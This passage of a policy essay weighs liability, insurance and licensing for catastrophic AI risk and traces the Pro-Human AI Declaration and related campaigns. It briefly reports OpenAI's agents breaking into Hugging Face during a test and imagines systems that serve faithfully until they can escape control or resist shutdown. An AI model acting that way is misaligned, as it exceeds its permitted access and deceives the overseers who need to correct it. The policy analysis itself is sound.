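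Futerman hoped that campaigners could leave this dispute aside. They can when the demand is for liability or inspection, which sceptics also want. A ban on superintelligence is harder for a sceptic to support, because asking for one seems to accept that companies might build it. She could still sign, on the grounds that banning something impossible harms nobody and undermines the companies' sales pitch, but she would first have to believe that the demand won't take attention away from nurses and tenants. There is some precedent for a joint text. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* reproduces a statement whose signatories acknowledged the possible harms of the most advanced models and asked governments to address "the full range of risks". That wording is broad enough for both sides, but it doesn't commit them to anything specific about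 loss of control.

The members' remedies can also conflict. Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan* proposes to block mergers, break up the largest companies and guarantee their rivals fair access to computing power. These measures would weaken a handful of powerful firms, but they might also give more firms the means to train dangerous systems and more reason to hurry. A union might welcome a fairer market, while a campaigner who fears loss of control would see a larger race unless the same law also limited what any of the rivals could build.

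### Why a lawsuit fails when the harm is extreme

Garcia sought accountability through a court after the harm, and penalties also come afterwards. Audits, licences and compulsory tests come before the harm, while it can still be prevented. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) lists four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether the companies could pay in full for the harm, whether victims would really sue, and what each system costs to run. A lawsuit over one death can do reasonably well by these standards. After a catastrophe, the company could not pay for all the harm, and in the worst case no one would be alive to sue.

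Suppose a company worth $100 billion develops a system that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. If the disaster happens, a court can take at most everything the company owns, so the company can expect to pay at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. It bears a hundredth of the expected harm it creates, and a company ten times as rich would bear a tenth.

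This distorts the company's decisions about whether to build the system and how careful to be. If the project is expected to make a profit of $20 billion, it is a very good bargain for the company but a terrible one for the world. A safety measure that costs $2 billion and halves the chance of disaster would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, but it would save the company only $500 million in expected payments, so a company that thinks only about money won't buy it.

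Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a defendant treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to them. His own example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The general rule is short. If *x* is what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident after that spending, *y* its assets and *h* the harm, the company chooses *x* to make

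*x* + *p(x)* × min(*y*, *h*)

as small as possible. Everyone else needs it to minimise *x* + *p(x)* × *h*. The two sums are the same as long as the company can pay. Once *h* is larger than *y*, further harm drops out of the company's calculation.

An accident far smaller than extinction could ruin an AI company, and the threat of that is serious. But it isn't enough, because the owners can't lose more than the whole company. They gain nothing financially by reducing a disaster that would do damage worth a hundred times the company's value to one that would do damage worth twice its value. This calculation leaves out that executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else, which should make them more careful than it implies, unless they think the chance is negligible.

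The legal standard also makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and Shavell finds that this rule gives a poor defendant a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose another measure would halve the risk for $800 million. Under strict liability, it would save the company only $500 million, so the company wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, if a court counts the measure as reasonable care, buying it removes the whole expected payment of $1 billion, so the company will buy it. Even then, the company will never spend more than $1 billion on safety to avoid lawsuits.

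Negligence is also hard to prove against an AI developer. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, points out that the victim must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury. Under current American law, declining to build the system doesn't count as such a step.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes changing liability law to cover extreme harm. He accepts that most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. Since a court could not collect damages after such a catastrophe, he wants it to collect them earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger.

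Weil's plan begins with strict liability. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, and he thinks they could treat the training of unpredictable AI systems as one. Courts would then add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation, to account for the catastrophe that might have happened. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil's essay in Noema, describes a system that reveals its harmful aims early, so that people can reprogram it or shut it down. A more cunning system might have served its users faithfully until it could escape their control.

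The breach of Hugging Face looks like such a near miss. Under Weil's plan, Hugging Face could ask OpenAI for its cleanup costs, and a court could add a charge for the risk that similar escapes by agents might one day do vastly more damage. The extra charge would apply only to the extent that precautions against the breach would also make a catastrophe less likely.

Suppose the $100 billion company's system has a 10% chance of causing a near miss that leads to a lawsuit. To make the company bear the full expected harm of $100 billion, the court would have to charge $1 trillion for the near miss. But it could collect only the $100 billion the company owns, so the company would expect to pay about $10 billion. That is ten times as much as under ordinary damages, but still only a tenth of the expected harm. The plan works better if near misses are common, because the court then has more chances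 to charge for the same danger.

Liability hardly works at all if no smaller accidents come first. Weil (2024) concedes this in *The limits of liability*, which lists catastrophes that come without warning among the things liability cannot handle. This is a large exception, because a main worry of people who fear loss of control is a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it. Weil also concedes that companies might learn to prevent the embarrassing small accidents without making the large one much less likely. He would tie the damages closely to measures that reduce both risks, which is a lot to expect of a judge.

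American law is also an obstacle, because courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks a legislature is more likely to change this than the courts. The legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung expect less of liability and see it as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil disputes this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

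### Insurance and permission

Weil would also make developers buy insurance. They are unlikely to buy enough by choice, because most of the premium would cover losses they couldn't have paid anyway. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a $5,000 premium and has to take the risk more seriously. On the same terms, the AI company could buy $500 billion of cover for $5 billion.

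An insurer that can observe how careful its customers are will charge a careless customer more. If it can't, Shavell finds that insurance may make customers less careful, since someone else now pays for the accident. Insurers would find it hard to judge how careful an advanced AI company is, because they have no record of past catastrophes to learn from.

Weil's version requires more cover for more dangerous abilities and forbids a company to train or release a system without it. The insurer then becomes, in effect, a private licensing office, and it may be more cautious than the developer. But insurers are judgment proof too, so one with $500 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion. Even if an insurer could sell a policy for the full $10 trillion, it would cost $100 billion a year, as much as everything the company owns, assuming the same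 odds applied every year. A strict insurance rule would therefore amount to a ban, even if lawmakers never voted for one.

A licensing authority can prevent damage by refusing to approve a system, whatever the company could pay in compensation. Shavell thinks governments should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. But regulators lack information, so he doesn't think regulation is enough by itself. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) recommends combining it with liability. Audit and transparency rules are weaker than a licence if they let outsiders inspect a system but not forbid it.

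OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a law that required approval only before release would have applied too late to prevent the break-in. People who fear losing control of a much more capable system therefore want approval to be required before a company trains it. They also need the law to state what the company must prove, because an authority that checked only for bias and harm to children could license a superintelligence that passed both checks.

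A demand for accountability can include a demand specific to catastrophe. A sceptic of catastrophic risk may want licences for chatbots that give medical advice, but has little reason to want a ban on training superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for such a ban. One could describe the ban as an extremely demanding licence requirement, and a coalition that already wants licences might find it easier to accept in that form.

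### Could a public laboratory lose control?

Imagine that a rich democracy sets up a publicly owned AI laboratory. Parliament oversees the laboratory, which publishes all its tests and pays no bonuses for speed. The staff train a system more capable than themselves and conclude that they can control it. Outside reviewers check the work and agree. They are all wrong, and by the time anyone notices, the system can stop people from shutting it down, even though nobody has hidden anything or made a fortune.

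The usual argument for catastrophe does not depend on who owns the laboratory. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which re-examines the argument critically, summarizes it as a chain from an intelligence explosion (AI that rapidly improves itself) to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment (the system's aims turn out to be deadly to people). Each step concerns what the technology can do or what it aims at.

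McCoy could reply that a public laboratory would have less reason to hurry and would listen to its critics, and that voters might refuse to let it build such a thing. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to want accountable developers. But it means that unaccountable companies make a catastrophe more likely, not that they are its only possible cause. Governments can also be in a hurry, especially when they fear a rival government. Futerman's argument fits the public laboratory better than McCoy's does, because he can object to the choice to build whoever makes it, including the laboratory's staff and parliament.

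Foreign developers are a harder problem for both. In the AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist*, co-director Amba Kak complains that whenever people ask about jobs, air, water or children, the White House will answer, "But what about China?" Her impatience makes sense for present harms, since China's AI programme is no reason to let a data centre pollute Memphis. But the question deserves a proper answer when the concern is loss of control, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger Memphis just as much if the laboratory that built it were in China as if it were in California.

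Lawsuits are of little use against foreign companies and governments. Weil warns that strict rules in one country may drive development to another, and that a court can't easily collect from a foreign company with few assets within its reach. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. The law often shields governments from being sued, and officials care more about politics than about damages. If a state took over its leading AI laboratories, liability would lose most of its effect just as the technology became more powerful.

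People who put catastrophe first therefore tend to address governments as well as companies. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for a deal between all the major powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China, so that the most dangerous stretch of development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on more powerful AI, arguing that nothing less would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

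A coalition that blames AI companies can adopt such a demand, but it has to state separately that the limits must also bind public and foreign laboratories, and that governments must agree on how to check compliance. Otherwise its members could reasonably think they had won once a government had broken up or taken over the American companies. Unions and parents have some influence over those companies as workers, customers and voters, but almost none over a laboratory abroad, and anger at American billionaires gives them little reason to spend years campaigning for a treaty.

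## What happens to catastrophic risk inside the "pro-human" frame?

Campaigners who blame unaccountable companies have trouble explaining why a careful public laboratory shouldn't build the same machines. Campaigners who call themselves "pro-human" find this easier, because they object to developers' attempts to build machines that replace people. Actors, pastors, teachers and people who fear extinction can all make that objection, and in March 2026 organisations representing all of them published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The declaration includes a ban on superintelligence, but most of the shorter versions that campaigners have presented to the public omit it.

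### The meeting in New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute organised the work. About 90 people met in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026, not knowing who else was coming until they walked in. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes union representatives sitting next to church leaders and conservative academics, and progressives who had once recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president in the same room as pro-Trump commentators. Participants who spoke to Nguyen had been in touch with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute and sent out the invitations.

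In 2017 the institute had held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed them, and all three now run leading AI companies. This time the institute invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, called this "a very deliberate design choice". She had noticed at other events that companies' size and money let their interests take over the discussion.

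According to the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the text in several workshops and finalised it after the New Orleans meeting ratified it. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), missed the meeting but helped draft the text. She told Nguyen that her union could perhaps have pressed for child safety alone, but lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and some conservatives joined in.

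The participants agreed quickly. At least 94% of them approved every principle, so at least that many must have approved the ban on superintelligence. But the institute had drafted the preamble and chosen the guests, some of whom worked for groups that campaign on extinction risk. The vote is therefore poor evidence of what the unions and churches would have asked for on their own.

The first organisations to sign included the AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also signed, but the AFL-CIO itself, the main American union federation, did not; the Future of Life Institute had initially given Nguyen the wrong name. Individual signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Megan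 Garcia, who had sued Character.AI.

By 23 November 2026 the declaration's website listed 313 organisations and more than 900 people. These totals exaggerate the breadth of organised support, since the list repeats some names and includes a photographer and a facility-services company. The AFT's signature is more significant because the declaration includes a catastrophe-specific demand. The launch statement of the People's AI Action Plan, which the union had also signed, contains no such demand.

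### The race to replace

The declaration's preamble contrasts two paths. On the first, which the institute calls a "race to replace", AI replaces people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions, while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. On the second, people use trustworthy, controllable AI tools to become more capable.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, explained the idea in his opening speech in New Orleans. *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson's account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, reports Aguirre's warning that people increasingly present AI as a substitute for human labour, and not just as a tool for attention, connection or intimacy. Aguirre described the race to artificial general intelligence as a race to replace human work, and the race to superintelligence as a race for power. He thought the winners of the second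 race would be disappointed, because a self-improving system would absorb power instead of giving it to its owners.

The idea of a race to replace covers a chatbot that keeps a teenager talking, because his parents can complain that a machine has taken the place of his friends. "Keep humans in control" fits this case badly because the chatbot is doing what its company intended. The idea of a race to replace also applies to public laboratories, since a government can replace people as thoroughly as a company can.

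Religious conservatives, for their part, object to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to pass beyond human limits. In a statement that Hardin includes in the release, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a transhumanist project to replace the human person and the family. Like the peace and women's groups in West Berlin, his institute has fitted its existing concerns into a shared story about their cause.

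The story also gives people who don't expect a catastrophe a reason to support the ban. Tegmark told AFP, in a report Dawn published, that superintelligence can by definition replace every human job. A screenwriter who thinks loss of control is science fiction may support the ban for that reason alone. But the ban would last only until scientists broadly agree that people can develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and there is strong public support. A safe and obedient superintelligence could still take her job, so only the requirement for public support would protect her.

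For present harms, whether AI is a tool or a replacement often depends on the employer. Suppose a hospital gives its Polish interpreter a program that prepares medical vocabulary, and she finds it useful. A year later the hospital dismisses her and puts the same program on a tablet beside the bed. A rule for hospitals or a union contract could have protected her job, but a rule for developers would not have, because the technology did not change.

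The story poses a different problem for people who fear loss of control. The preamble lists dangers to social stability, national security, prosperity, civil liberties, privacy, democracy, childhood, family, faith and community, but it doesn't mention extinction. The closest it comes is a complaint that an influential fringe wants to alter or replace humanity. Most people who fear loss of control fear that developers with no such aim will accidentally build a system they can't stop. Readers of the preamble could easily conclude that the danger comes from a few people with sinister ambitions and that better-intentioned developers would build safe AI.

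### Sorting the principles

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* contains 33 principles under five headings. AFP reported 34, probably because the version on the event's page prints the principle about honest claims for AI systems twice. The headings mix different kinds of harm, so the table sorts the principles by their main concern.

| Main concern | Principles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | No superintelligence until it meets the conditions; no systems that can self-replicate, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 2 |
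| Catastrophe and other harms | Humanity stays in control; people can override AI; off switches; independent review of highly autonomous systems; no irreversible limits on humanity's future; criminal penalties for executives | 6 |
| Harm to children, mental health and relationships | Protection of family and community bonds; no exploitation of children; children's right to grow; tests of chatbots before release; no addictive design; no enfeeblement of users | 6 |
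| Machines that pass for people | Labels on AI-generated content; no false identity; no legal personhood | 3 |
| Loss of privacy and liberty | Individual liberty; rights over personal data; no exploitation of mental or emotional data | 3 |
| Concentrated wealth and power | No monopolies; shared prosperity; no bailouts or exemptions; genuine value; democratic decisions about major changes; no capture of regulators | 6 |
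| Unreliable products and unaccountable companies | Honest claims; trustworthiness; professional duties; no use of AI as a liability shield; developer liability; independent safety standards; explanations of failures | 7 |

Only two principles are clearly specific to catastrophe. Someone who thinks loss of control is impossible has little reason to forbid systems that resist shutdown, although they would presumably want people to control nuclear weapons. The ban on autonomous self-improvement may soon matter in practice. Aguirre told the meeting that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could already write and improve its own code. A regulator would have to decide how much human direction would keep such work from counting as autonomous.

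The two principles matter more than their share of the 33 suggests, because the principles differ greatly in how much they would disrupt the industry. Companies could label AI-generated pictures and carry on almost as before, while a ban on superintelligence would end a project on which some of them have staked their future. The ban is also third on the list, where readers are unlikely to miss it.

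Some of the principles in the second row are almost specific to catastrophic risk. One would require an independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system, unless it is obvious that people can control it. Such a review could stop a dangerous system from being built, which a test before release could not. But someone sceptical of catastrophic risk might still want one for automated weapons or for software that trades billions of dollars. The rule against irreversible limits on humanity's future would cover an AI takeover, but also an ordinary dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent.

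The principle on criminal penalties would make executives liable to prosecution in two very different cases, for prohibited systems aimed at children and for systems that cause catastrophic harm. In the press release, the second case became "certain egregious AI harm". AFP then described criminal liability for executives whose products cause "serious harm". Ordinary shortening and paraphrasing could have removed the reference to catastrophe without anyone intending it.

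None of the principles deals with present harms from data centres' electricity use, water use and noise, or from biased algorithms, the original concern of many AI ethics researchers. Biased credit scoring would probably have been a difficult subject for this coalition, given conservatives' suspicion of "woke AI". The principles also do less for jobs than the preamble promises. They call for shared prosperity and democratic decisions about how AI transforms work, but they don't limit layoffs or give workers a right to negotiate over new technology.

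### Agreeing with the spirit

Signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* commits an organisation to fairly little. In the PDF version that the Future of Life Institute published, only the institute signs the preamble, and the signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. A church could therefore sign because it supports the declaration's demands on behalf of children, and truthfully tell its members that it has no view on superintelligence.

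In a supplement on the declaration's website, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute also supports the "spirit" of the text and adds eight demands about labour, none of them about superintelligence. A supplement was to be expected, since the declaration has so little on workers' rights. The institute explains in its own words why AI matters to unions, which is better evidence of joining than a signature alone, but it leaves the demands about catastrophe to others. Like the ecology groups in West Berlin, it had to put its remedies in a separate text, while the ban was in the joint one.

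Project Liberty Institute, which works on digital technology and democracy, signed with reservations. It thinks the provisions on liability and on competition between AI companies need more work. Signatories could evidently disagree in public and still join, yet the institute raised no objection to the ban on superintelligence. That is mildly encouraging for supporters of the ban, though it may also mean that the ban seemed too distant to argue about.

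The pro-human frame's new allies do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, told the newspaper that on no other issue were figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader fighting for the same thing.

### Ekō's petition

Ekō, an international campaigning group, has turned the declaration into a petition and hopes for a million signatures. Its version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opens by describing Elon Musk and Altman racing to conquer AI, with the rest of the world as their laboratory. It complains of surveillance, addicted children, propaganda, media full of "slop" (worthless AI-generated material), and higher energy and healthcare bills. It mentions the greatest danger briefly, saying that AI should enrich humanity,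 "not wipe us out". The petition asks for laws against "runaway AI" but does not mention the ban on superintelligence, which is in the institute's PDF that it links to.

Ekō's petition includes a complaint about energy bills, a grievance that many people feel every month but that has no counterpart in the 33 principles. It leaves out the demand that the institute has worked on for years. This makes sense for a petition that has to persuade strangers in a few seconds, but it changes what they support by signing.

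Other versions drop still more, or put some of it back:

- *Pro Human Declaration* blames billionaires for infiltrating government and has no line about extinction. Its pledge consists of the declaration's five headings.
- Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) presents only the five headings, from keeping humans in charge to making AI companies accountable.
- *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces the preamble and the whole first group of principles, including the ban on superintelligence and the bar on self-replicating systems. The statement that people agree to when they sign is much vaguer. It asks governments and companies to protect human dignity, creativity, work and relationships, hold powerful AI companies accountable and invest in technology that improves people's lives.

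A petition of this kind could later make it hard to show how many signers want to ban superintelligence. A man might sign because of his electricity bill and never open the PDF, and campaigners might then present his name to a senator as support for the declaration. If she asked how many signers want the ban, the campaigners could honestly say only that the signers supported a text that included it. A lobbyist for an AI company could reply that many of them may have signed for other reasons.

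### The institute's own advertisements

The Future of Life Institute also left the ban out of "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign it launched in February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, reports that the campaign could cost up to $8 million and that the institute began with a six- or seven-figure sum in each of Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

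One advertisement celebrates the hands that built America, with the message that a machine cannot take pride in a day's work or teach a son right from wrong. It ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Combs, in *'Protect what's human'*, describes another, in which a narrator asks whether children will still have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. Neither advertisement mentions superintelligence. Garcia, who endorsed the campaign, is talking about children and chatbots when she warns in the launch announcement that AI must come back "under human control before it's too late".

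Combs points out that a few months earlier, the same institute had gathered hundreds of prominent people to call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its leaders are therefore very unlikely to have forgotten the subject. The press release for the declaration shows the same choice. Hardin and AFP illustrate the principles with the same three examples: the bar on AI personhood, labels for AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives.

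The institute can defend the advertisements without giving up its aims. It says it wants to reach people who already feel AI's effects, and a minute of television is too short to explain why scientists might be unable to control a future system. People who join because of their children may later listen to an argument about superintelligence. This strategy is reasonable if somebody eventually makes that argument. However, the links on the declaration's website lead in the opposite direction. Visitors who have just read the ban and want to join the mailing list go to the companion site for "Protect What's Human".

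In the poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, so unpopularity doesn't explain the ban's absence either. The institute may still have judged that jobs and children move people more.

### Humans First

Humans First set out to supply the movement with organisers. The idea came from Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme *War Room*. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen doubts AI will lead to collective ruin but thought warnings of it were compelling enough to start a social movement. In 2025 he talked to the leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a research and lobbying non-profit. Two of its staff incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and the center lent the group money.

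Humans First began with separate organisers for the left and the right. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, worked alongside Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump. In March, dozens of people came to a meeting in a New York church. Spitfire News reports that the agenda covered everyday concerns about AI and a pledge for politicians to refuse money from "Big AI", a list of 11 companies that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Politicians can sign the pledge, which treats the leading AI companies as opponents, without believing anything about what those companies' systems might become.

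The arrangement lasted about a month. In April Humans First became a conservative organisation chaired by Kremer, who had helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Kremer told Transformer that activists have to trust their leaders, and that official ties to the other party make this difficult. Attacks from investors close to Trump also seem to have played a part. The investors accused Humans First of being a front for effective altruism, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) raised the same question about its origins. Allen left because of the split. McCoy, who had argued that jobs and data centres were symptoms of unaccountable power, helped set up a separate left-wing organisation before leaving too.

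Bannon and Weingarten could sign the same declaration because neither had to answer for the other afterwards. Working together under a shared name, budget and chair is much more demanding.

By the summer Humans First had turned to data centres. In July it held a national day of protest, and more than 30 people demonstrated in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Renee Spaziani, a local organiser, did not know who Kremer was until a journalist explained that day. Few of the protesters knew more about Humans First than its name. They used the day to hold a protest they already wanted, and had not really joined the group.

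Kremer also argues for AI safety in Congress, and her group's activity still has some connection to catastrophic risk. Companies need data centres to train more capable systems, so enough local refusals could slow them down. But a company that loses in Kenilworth can try the next town. If it succeeds there, the training goes ahead even though Kenilworth's residents got everything they asked for.

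### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

A different set of campaigners adopted the "pro-human" label on 15 September 2026, when Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced a coalition of groups from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building. Aguirre is one of its co-founders, and the Future of Life Institute has a seat on its steering committee.

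The Pro-Human AI Coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its members plan to coordinate policy, work with countries other than the United States and China, and create demand for better AI products. They also want to design a "pro-human AI stack", the layers of technology on which AI services run. These are plans for building a different kind of AI. A ban on superintelligence could accompany them, but it is not among the coalition's stated aims.

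The word "safe" leaves room for catastrophic risk, and some members work on it. But an investor who funds fairer chatbots can also call himself pro-human without asking anyone to stop. The coalition plans to base its campaigns on messages proven in tests to move people from concern to action, so the people who run those tests may decide whether it ever talks to the public about superintelligence.

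### Is the ban still in the frame?

Supporters of the declaration can count it as an achievement that teachers, actors and evangelical leaders signed a text containing a demand that had come mostly from people worried about extinction. The organisations add more than the famous names, since Bannon, Rice and the broadcaster Glenn Beck had already backed a prohibition in 2025. When a lawmaker objects that only a few computer scientists want a ban, a campaigner can show them the list of signatories. The institute could not have assembled that list if it had insisted that everyone first accept the argument about extinction.

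Critics can reply that the campaigns that reach the most people could continue almost unchanged without the demand for a ban. The advertisements would be the same, and so would most of Ekō's petition and the protests in New Jersey. On this reading, the institute has gathered signatures for the ban but is spending its money on other demands.

Both descriptions are accurate, and they concern different stages of a campaign. The second test is whether catastrophe-specific demands survive. The text passes it, which the People's AI Action Plan was never written to do, but the publicity mostly fails. Absorption is not yet complete, because the institute can still quote the full text, but busy signatories can easily forget a demand that the publicity seldom repeats.

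Stronger evidence would be a teachers' union using its own staff to lobby for the ban, or a pastor explaining it to a congregation. Richardson provides partial evidence by telling religious readers about Aguirre's warning that self-improving systems could become harder to control, and by inviting them to sign the declaration. But she doesn't mention the ban.

### Mustafa Suleyman's signature

The Future of Life Institute kept AI companies out of the meeting in New Orleans, but their executives can still sign. On 23 November 2026 the website listed Yoshua Bengio (a leading AI scientist), Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman ahead of the other individual endorsers. A year earlier, as head of Microsoft AI, Suleyman had announced a team to build superintelligence. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that he wanted it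 to serve humanity.

His language is close to the declaration's. In remarks that Windows Central reproduces, he says superintelligence should not replace or threaten our species, and that it is "crazy" to have to declare this. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) also reports a promise that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that had the potential to "run away from us".

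The promise and the declaration differ over who decides whether a system is safe, and when. Under Suleyman's promise, Microsoft develops the system, looks for signs of danger and stops if it finds them. The declaration prohibits development until scientists outside the company broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. If Microsoft's staff were confident that the system was safe but most other scientists were not, only the promise would let them continue.

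Suleyman might have signed because he accepts the ban, in which case his old plan for a superintelligence team needs an explanation. He might believe the ban doesn't cover a superintelligence designed to serve people, although the text makes no such exception. Or he might agree with the general spirit, as the PDF allows. His signature alone doesn't show which of these is true, and it doesn't commit Microsoft to anything.

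It does show that the declaration is less hostile to frontier labs than some of the campaigns around it. Humans First asks politicians to refuse AI companies' money, and Ekō blames Musk and Altman. The declaration opposes a kind of AI and the concentration of power that goes with it, so the head of a lab can sign if he believes, or wants others to believe, that his own AI will be pro-human. This could help people who fear a catastrophe, because a ban will be easier to pass if some developers accept it. They could start by asking Suleyman whether Microsoft will stop work on superintelligence until both of the declaration's conditions are met.

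## What do message tests show about these frames?

The Pro-Human AI Coalition wants to campaign with messages that have worked in tests, and researchers have run quite a few tests of messages about AI. Pollsters find large majorities in favour of all three frames, but in two studies that compared single harms, warnings of extinction came last. These results can fit together because people can agree with a demand without worrying about the problem, and can worry about a problem for years without acting on it.

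### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely American voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026. The institute weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It also took account of attention checks, which included questions about politicians who do not exist. The margin of error is ±4.7 percentage points.

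For the main questions, voters chose between two opposing statements.

| Pro-human statement | Opposing statement | Chose the pro-human statement | Chose the opposing statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI serves people, humans stay in charge and companies are accountable | AI moves fast, with few heavy rules | 80% | 10% |
| AI stays under human control | AI gets more independence, for speed and scale | 77% | 11% |
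| AI should not replace relationships, and children need extra protection | AI may be a tutor, coach or companion to people who want one | 73% | 15% |
| Companies are responsible for harms, under clear safety standards | Companies answer only for real negligence and fraud | 72% | 15% |
| Policy prevents AI monopolies and spreads the benefits | Concentration is natural, and policy should not punish size | 69% | 16% |

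The pro-human statement that won 80%, which the table abbreviates, described six things: AI that serves people without replacing them, humans in charge, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and relationships, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. A voter who cares about any one of these will probably choose that statement, even if she is indifferent to the rest. If 600 voters fell into six equal groups that each cared about a different part, all 600 would choose the statement, although only 100 would care about any particular part.

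Voters also could not choose a combination, such as fast progress with strict liability. The opposing statement, at least in the institute's summary, does not mention new medicines or competition with China, both of which AI companies would bring up in a real campaign. Even so, majorities of both Trump voters (73%) and Harris voters (89%) chose the pro-human statement.

Human control's 77% and accountability's 72% in the table are not directly comparable, because the two messages were tested against different alternatives. Few people want AI to have more independence, the alternative to human control, but a sensible voter might well think it is enough to punish companies for negligence and fraud, the alternative to accountability.

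Bundling does not explain all the agreement, because agreement was also high when the institute asked about its principles one at a time. About 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, and 77% wanted an independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system. The ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe had the lowest agreement of the principles in the published summary, at 69%, but only 9% disagreed. The wording probably helped, because voters could support the ban whether they expected scientists to agree next year or never, and the question did not mention the ban's possible drawbacks.

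### Agreement, concern and action

A voter agrees with a demand if she tells a pollster she supports it. She is concerned if the problem still bothers her when she also has the rent and her mother's health to worry about, and she acts if she gives something up for it, such as an evening or $20.

People ranked AI as a problem below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, as Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025).

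Sources disagree about whether fear of losing control of AI has declined. Trippenbach and colleagues write that about 60% of people in various polls are concerned and that this share has held steady. An essay by a technology founder, *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, cites Seismic for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and Scala work for Seismic and describe no such fall, so the reported decline needs checking before anyone bases a strategy on it.

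The link from opinion to action is weaker than campaigners might hope. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes, and signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, these participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

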